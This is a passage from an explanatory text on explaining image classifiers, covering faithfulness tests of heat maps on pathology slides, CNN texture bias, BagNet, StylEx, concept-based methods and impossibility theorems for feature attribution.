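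Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, leave the classifier as it is and calculate the contributions afterwards. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and divides it up at each layer on the way back to the tiles. At the attention step, the relevance $R_d$ of combined feature *d* goes to the tiles in proportion to what each one put into it:

$$R_k = \sum_d \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_i a_i h_{id}}\, R_d$$

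In the three-tile example, this again gives −0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The method treats the attention weights as constants, so it also ignores how the other weights change when a tile is removed.

### Tests with digits and with real slides

Hense and colleagues first tested the methods on sets of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits counted for or against a label. In one task, a set is positive if it contains more of the digits 4, 6 and 8 than of 5, 7 and 9, not counting repeats. In another, it is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 2 matters only if there is also a 1 or a 3. The table shows how well each method separated the digits that counted for the label from those that counted against it, where 1 is perfect. "Tile alone" is the prediction for each digit on its own, which amounts to a probability map.

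| Method | 4, 6, 8 against 5, 7, 9 | Neighbouring digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Tile alone | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Additive contributions | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| xMIL | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Attention was barely better than random in the first task, as expected, because it cannot show evidence against a label. The additive networks also classified the sets less accurately than the others, with an AUC of 0.77 for the neighbouring digits, compared with 0.88 for ordinary attention pooling. They add up separate contributions, which does not suit a task that depends on combinations. Telling the two lung cancers apart may not depend on combinations, which would explain why Javed and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy there.

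Nobody knows the true contribution of each tile in a real slide, so Hense and colleagues removed tiles in each map's order of importance, most important first, and recorded how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell. This test is more natural than masking pixels in a photograph, because these networks accept any number of tiles. The table gives the average probability during removal for networks with ordinary attention pooling. Lower values mean a more faithful map.

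| Map | Breast cancer spread to lymph nodes | Lung cancer type | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Tile alone | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| xMIL | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

For the lung cancers, a probability map was clearly more faithful than an attention map. This supports Frank's choice, though his network averaged its tiles and had no attention weights. xMIL was more faithful than either map. The test covered only slides that the networks had classified correctly, and the researchers were testing their own method.

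Probability maps did worse on transformers, which let every tile affect the features of every other. For the TP53 mutation, the average was 0.73 for probability maps, 0.64 for attention and 0.24 for xMIL. In one example, the transformer wrongly gave a slide of an HPV-infected head and neck tumour a score close to 0 for HPV, yet every tile on its own scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The probability map was therefore almost uniform and contradicted the transformer's prediction.

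The xMIL map of the same slide marked evidence for HPV at the edge of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found more lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, at the edge, which is a known but unreliable sign of the infection. The network plausibly used these lymphocytes as evidence there. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare tiles that differ only in their lymphocytes.

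A larger study by the same group, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, further supports both kinds of map. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on ten collections of slides, with three kinds of network. They removed tiles from most to least important and in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves. Attention maps were unfaithful in almost all cases. Single tiles, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients consistently did best. But in the 2024 tests, Integrated Gradients had done no better than a random order on the lung cancers with a transformer, so even a method with a good reputation should be tested on the network in question.

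### Maps and pathologists' outlines

CAMELYON16 is a collection of lymph node slides from women with breast cancer. Some slides contain metastases (cancer that has spread from the breast), which often occupy less than 1% of the slide. Javed and colleagues had a pathologist outline all of the cancer in the 129 test slides. They compared the outlines with two maps from the same additive network, one showing its attention weights and the other its contributions.

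The area under the precision-recall curve, the measure used in the chest X-ray studies, was 0.42 for the additive map and 0.36 for the attention map. At each map's best threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 0.47 for the additive map and 0.43 for the attention map. The additive map was slightly better, but both were far from the pathologist's outline. Some of the false alarms were germinal centres, normal structures in a lymph node where immune cells multiply. These structures led the network to call several healthy slides cancerous, so in those cases the additive map correctly showed what the network had relied on, even though the tissue was not cancerous.

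The tumour's outline is a fairer standard for judging maps of lymph node slides than maps of lung cancer types. A lymph node slide is classed as cancer because it contains a metastasis, so a sound network should rely on the metastasis. A lung slide contains a tumour whichever of the two cancers it shows, so a map that fits the outline perfectly rules out some shortcuts outside the tumour but does not show why the network chose squamous carcinoma over adenocarcinoma.

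### Heat maps in 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers still use attention maps as explanations. *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) places CLAM's attention scores at the tiles' original positions, blurs them with a Gaussian filter and colours them from blue to red. It describes the scores as representing each region's diagnostic importance, an interpretation that the tests above contradict. The blurring also makes the map look more continuous than the scores are.

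*Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) omits the blurring so that the maps show the network's own scores, though it still rescales them to between 0 and 1 within each slide. Pathologists reviewed the maps and found them consistent with tumour regions. The paper rightly calls this qualitative evidence, since a tile can lie inside a tumour and still count against the predicted type. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) shows the attention map of a squamous lung carcinoma beside a pathologist's outline, but one slide isn't enough to tell how often the map and outline agree.

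*MI-Hyper* (2026) displays attention more carefully, multiplying each weight by the number of tiles in the slide. A value of 1 then means the tile counts as much as it would in a plain average, and 10 means ten times as much, so slides with different numbers of tiles can be compared. The researchers also chose the slides by fixed rules, which kept them from showing only the most convincing maps. But they had no pathologist's outlines for these examples, and the weights still don't show whether a tile counted for or against the predicted class.

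*ReaMIL* (2026) measures how few tiles the network needs to reach its diagnosis, which an attention map does not show. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) trains a second set of attention weights that stays close to the original weights but leads to a different prediction. The first map is meant to show evidence for the diagnosis and the second evidence against it. In a digit task like those of Hense and colleagues, the two maps together scored 89.7% at identifying evidence for and against the label, compared with 76.8% for additive contributions and 53.1% for ordinary attention.

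Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also checked heat maps without relying on a pathologist's judgement. They trained a network to predict a gene's activity from a slide, using only one measurement per sample. They then compared the network's heat maps with spatial transcriptomics, a laboratory technique that measures gene activity at many points in the tissue, and found that the two can correlate. This check is so far a proof of concept, and it works only for labels that a laboratory can measure point by point.

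Even a faithful map of tiles does not show how the network combines them. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a network's behaviour matches rules that people can read. A map also does not show what the network found inside a tile. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) trains a second network to break the tile features into a limited set of recurring patterns, and reports that many match features pathologists already use. Because the classifier works from these patterns, researchers can change one and see whether the diagnosis changes.

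## A cat with elephant skin: the feature that neither map names

Researchers can change a single feature of a cat picture to test whether a network relies on it, which nobody knows how to do for a painted hand. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) merged a photograph of a tabby cat with a close-up of elephant skin using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface texture of another. The result has the outline and face of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

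A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled the original photograph a tabby cat, with a probability of 71.1%. For the merged picture, it gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat.

### Texture or outline

Geirhos and his co-authors made 1,280 such pictures, 80 for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and tested people and four CNNs on them. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing in the viewer's brain, because the networks make only a single pass. Viewers then clicked one of the 16 categories. The researchers had told them there was no right answer. The table counts only answers that matched either the outline or the texture.

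| | Followed the outline | Followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, and the table leaves out answers that matched neither source. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than they look, but people and networks differed greatly.

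Silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, gave a similar result. The networks did much worse on them than people did. That evidence is weaker, since the networks had trained only on photographs and may have failed because drawings were new to them. The merged pictures look more like photographs, and the researchers built them only from source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly.

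The Grad-CAM maps of the boxer and the tiger cat come from VGG-16, the network that followed texture most often. It may have relied mainly on the cat's striped fur rather than its ears and whiskers, and the map would look much the same either way.

CNNs can learn to prefer outline to texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these pictures. Its share of outline answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. Its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version, but a network trained on both collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 76.7%. The network trained only on repainted pictures was also more accurate than the ordinary version under almost every kind of image distortion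 except blurring.

The four networks in the table date from 2012 to 2015, and the retraining shows that whether a network relies more on texture or shape depends strongly on its training pictures. No single figure therefore describes current models, and each classifier has to be tested separately. Researchers are still trying to make CNNs rely more on shape, for example in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

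### Two classifiers with the same maps

Suppose that two classifiers distinguish cats from elephants. One measures only the texture of the animal's surface, and the other only its outline. Each reduces what it measures in a tile to a number *f*, which is 1 for a cat, 0 for an elephant and 0.5 for plain background. A tile adds 4*f* − 2 to the score for cat, and the sigmoid function, the two-class form of softmax, turns a score into a probability. For a single tile this gives

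$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4f-2)}}$$

In all the training and test photographs, cat-shaped animals have fur and elephant-shaped animals have elephant skin, so the two measurements always agree. For simplicity, the whole animal fits into one tile in this example.

For an ordinary photograph of a cat, both classifiers compute a score of 2 for the tile with the cat and 0 for every background tile. Their class activation maps are therefore identical, and so are their probability maps, with 0.88 at the cat and 0.5 elsewhere. Covering the cat with a grey square, which sets *f* to 0.5, lowers the overall probability from 0.88 to 0.5 for both classifiers. More photographs of the same kind would not tell the classifiers apart, because the two would agree on each one.

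| Picture | Texture | Outline | Probability of cat from texture | Probability of cat from outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Elephant | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cat with elephant skin | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The two classifiers' overall probabilities for the picture of the elephant-skinned cat are enough to show which classifier is which. Their maps for this picture also differ.

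A pixel-level map might distinguish the two classifiers on an ordinary photograph by marking the inside of the cat for one and its edge for the other. However, the tests with scrambled weights showed that some pixel maps trace edges regardless of what the network has learned. Finer resolution also cannot separate two properties of the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of fur.

The hand in the portrait of Wtenbogaert presents the same difficulty. If Rembrandt shaded knuckles and handled paint differently from his pupils, a network could learn either difference and colour the hand the same blue. The Franks' experiments with tile size narrow down the scale of the relevant feature but do not identify the feature itself.

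### BagNet: a complete account by region

A map that accounted for every part of the decision might seem to solve the problem. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier called BagNet that has such a map. It is a ResNet-50 in which detectors of a single pixel replace many of the 3 by 3 detectors, so each cell of the last feature maps depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes a list of 2,048 features $h_i$ for each patch *i* and a class score from each list, then averages the scores over all $N$ patches:

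$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c^\top h_i$$

The patches' shares add up exactly to the class score, as in a class activation map, but in BagNet nothing outside a patch can affect its share. The class score also doesn't depend on how the patches fit together, so five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

With five guesses per picture, BagNet reached 87.6% accuracy on ImageNet using 33-pixel patches and 80.5% using 17-pixel patches, which is about as good as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. It also processes 570 pictures per second, compared with about 155 for BagNet.

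Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that gave the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these patches often show fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers tend to pose holding up the fish, so fingers predict the label well. The network recognises book jackets mainly by the text on them, and it labelled a picture of a miniskirt as a book jacket because of some conspicuous letters.

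The account by region is complete, but a person still has to guess what the patches have in common. The evidence for tench could be the colour of skin, the parallel edges of the fingers or the contrast between pink and green. Recolouring the hand or replacing the background could test these possibilities.

BagNet's design does rule out some features. A patch 17 pixels wide cannot contain the outline of a whole fish, so the network cannot be using that outline. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on their repainted pictures and found that small patches, which are enough to classify many ordinary photographs, were rarely enough there. With 9-pixel patches, accuracy was 10.0%, down from 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet, while a normal ResNet-50 dropped only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

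Like CAPE, BagNet is a separate classifier, so it does not necessarily show how another network decides. Its scores with 33-pixel patches are fairly close to those of VGG-16, with a correlation of 0.88. VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of pictures correctly after an algorithm scrambled their shapes but kept their textures, compared with 90.1% of the originals. BagNet is a poorer guide to deeper networks, in which distant parts of a picture affect one another more.

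### Edited pictures

The researchers who made the elephant-skinned cat already suspected that texture mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a method that automatically searches for the properties that matter to a classifier and shows each one by editing the picture. These edits are called counterfactual explanations because they show what the classifier's output would have been if something in the picture had been different.

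StylEx first trains a generator, a network that produces realistic pictures from a list of numbers. A second network, the encoder, converts a real photograph into numbers from which the generator can rebuild it. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the original photograph, and training penalizes it if the output for the rebuilt picture is different. This encourages the generator to reproduce the details the classifier depends on. StylEx then changes the generator's style settings one at a time, runs the classifier on each edited picture and keeps the settings that change the class score most.

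For a classifier of cats and dogs, the strongest settings controlled whether the mouth was open, the shape of the eyes and whether the ears were pointed or drooping.

In a user study, participants watched two animations of the same property changing in different pictures, then picked which of two new animations showed that property. For the cat and dog classifier, they were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 65% for properties found by an older method. Guessing would give 50%. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For the classifiers of faces and of cats and dogs, all but one of StylEx's properties had a word that every participant used, such as "glasses" for the strongest property of a classifier that judged people's age.

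Changing up to ten of the strongest properties reversed the classifier's answer for only 25% of the cat and dog pictures, and it took 40 to reverse 94%. The paper attributes this to the large visual differences between the two animals. Ten were enough for 91.2% of the pictures of healthy or diseased leaves and for all of the retinal scans, which were classified by whether they showed a complication of diabetes. This is promising for categories with subtle visual differences, and the strongest properties matched known signs of disease. But doctors already had names for those signs, so the result does not show that people could name a new one.

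The study of the animations shows that people can recognise the change, but the generator may also have altered pixels that nobody notices, and those may have changed the classifier's answer. Selvaraju and colleagues' "airliner" example shows that an imperceptible alteration can have a large effect. To check whether the ears matter, for instance, someone could compare the classifier's answers for the edited pictures with its answers for photographs of real animals that differ mainly in their ears.

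StylEx also describes only the classifier. If adding glasses makes the classifier predict an older age, that may reflect a bias in its training data. The method is also limited to what its generator has learned to draw. When the researchers trained a generator without the classifier, it produced only healthy retinas, and its edits reversed none of the classifier's decisions. A generator would probably need far more than the Franks' 76 portraits to learn to draw Rembrandt's hands.

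### Concepts instead of regions

Concept methods leave the picture unchanged and split the explanation by feature. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind xMIL. Their version, CRP, follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen detector:

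$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j*, and $z_{ij}/z_j$ is the share of *j*'s input that came from unit *i* in the layer below. The factor $\delta_j$ is 1 if *j* belongs to the chosen detector and 0 otherwise. This gives a separate heat map for each detector. The method also adds example pictures in which the same detector contributed strongly to a prediction, to indicate what the detector responds to.

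An ordinary heat map for a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, marked mainly the head. CRP found that a detector for the dots on the bird's body contributed most, and that other detectors responded to a red spot and to black eyes. In another test, several detectors responded to the same buttons on a remote control. Those for round buttons counted toward "remote control", while one for the layout of a keyboard counted against it. For a picture of a laptop, their roles were almost reversed. An ordinary map adds up these opposing contributions at each place, so it doesn't show which detectors counted for the class and which counted against it.

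Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people detect a shortcut. They trained two networks, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants correctly identified 89.1% of the cases where the border had affected the prediction and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, and with Integrated Gradients, participants performed close to chance. They knew in advance which shortcut to look for, and a border is easy to see and name. Participants also rated CRP's explanations the least clear of all.

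The researchers acknowledge that the labels "dots" and "red spot" are their own interpretations of the example pictures. If every example shows a red spot with a dark edge, the detector may be responding to the colour, the edge or both.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for concepts that may be spread over many detectors. They collect the pictures that the network assigned to a class, including its mistakes, and cut them into crops. The network's responses to the crops form a table $A$, with one row per crop, which the method approximates as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

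$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of responses, and $U$ records how much of each concept a crop contains. The method then measures how strongly the network's output depends on each concept, and it can draw a map for each one. If a concept looks like a mixture, the researchers repeat the procedure on an earlier layer to split it up.

In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the moon a "shovel", and an ordinary heat map did not explain why. CRAFT's two most important concepts appeared to be dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow. That makes the error understandable, although people again chose the name "ski trousers" after looking at crops. Fel and colleagues also had participants learn to predict a network's answers, as in the experiments with wolves, leaves and foxes. CRAFT helped significantly in two of three scenarios.

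CRAFT could probably help tell the two invented classifiers apart. A crop from the middle of a cat's flank contains fur but no outline, so only the texture classifier would respond to it as it would to a cat. But no crop can separate a brushstroke's colour from its texture, so people who look at crops that share both may name the wrong one.

### Pictures of a whole class

Another way to look for the feature is to generate a picture that the network scores highly for one class. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise that score. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, did this with a vision transformer trained on tissue images, making 8,192 adjustments per picture. The pictures for squamous lung carcinoma suggested keratin, and those for lung adenocarcinoma suggested glands.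 Pathologists use these signs to distinguish the two cancers on Frank's slides.

The people who wrote those descriptions knew which class each picture represented. In a stricter test, four pathologists labelled real and generated pictures independently. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For nine types of tissue from the bowel, including fat, muscle and tumour, kappa was 0.75 for real images and 0.31 for the generated ones. The pathologists could still recognise fat and lymphocytes well, but they often confused muscle with connective tissue.

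Agreement fell further as the classes became finer. This was clearest for activation atlases, which group the network's responses to many real images and generate a picture for each group. The pathologists labelled these pictures once with related adenocarcinomas merged into one class and once with each cancer separate.

| Collection | Kappa with adenocarcinomas merged | Kappa with each cancer separate |
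|---|---|---|
| Five cancers | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Eleven cancers | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The classifier correctly classified 86% of real images from the eleven cancers, so it had found differences that the pathologists could not reliably read from the atlas. The method explains only part of this gap. Agreement on real images also fell with finer classes, and cancers of the colon and the rectum look very similar under a microscope. There were also just four pathologists, and only one was board-certified.

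Generated pictures also depend on the layer and settings researchers choose. Gustav and colleagues describe them as exploratory summaries of what a network has learned, and do not claim they explain its individual decisions. A picture with visible glands suggests that glands can raise the score for adenocarcinoma, but on a particular slide the network may have relied on something else.

### A theorem about attributions

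Many heat maps give each pixel a number, from which viewers may try to infer what would happen if the pixel changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by averaging over many combinations of the other features.

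The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the features add up to the model's output for the picture minus its output for a baseline, such as a black image, or minus its average output over a set of baseline images. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same number as it would if its function were the whole model.

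To see the problem, suppose two models each have a single feature, with a baseline value of 0 and an actual value of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.7 at the actual value. The first model's output rises in a straight line and keeps rising past the actual value. The second model's output rises to 0.9 halfway, then falls to 0.7 at the actual value and keeps falling. Completeness requires the method to give the feature 0.7 in both cases. But if the feature increases to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 0.77 and the second's falls to 0.66.

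The theorem extends this to models with many features. Choose any two ways in which a model might respond to changes in a feature near its present value, such as rising and falling. There are then two models that respond in these ways and get the same attribution for that feature. A user who has only the attributions cannot tell them apart, so for any rule the user adopts,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

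Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second kind of response when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the first kind is present. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better.

The theorem's main conditions are that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. The kind of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the picture and another way further away, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The theorem does not hold for purely linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. It also does not apply to plain gradients if the changes are small enough, because gradients depend only on the model's behaviour at the picture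 itself.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which may never arise in trained networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the attribution has the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of cases for a very simple family of one-feature formulas. They then trained CNNs on three standard collections of small images and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, but so did gradients and SmoothGrad, so the theorem alone cannot explain the poor results. The experiments also treated single pixels as features, which few people looking at a heat map want to know about.

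The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to the output, or probability maps, which do not divide the output among features. It also does not contradict the tests on tumour slides in which Integrated Gradients did well, because those tests removed whole tiles and measured average results for particular networks.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are correlated, no complete ranking of them by importance can be both faithful and stable. For example, if retraining on cats and elephants sometimes produces the texture classifier and sometimes the outline classifier, a faithful ranking has to change from one to the other, although accuracy stays the same.

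Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. This can take many runs even for a limited question, such as whether a model that responds fairly smoothly is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. For that question, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. Testing a whole feature can take far fewer runs, since a single elephant-skinned cat is enough to tell the two invented classifiers apart. But someone first has to think of texture and find a way to change it, and nobody yet knows what to change in the case of Wtenbogaert's hand.
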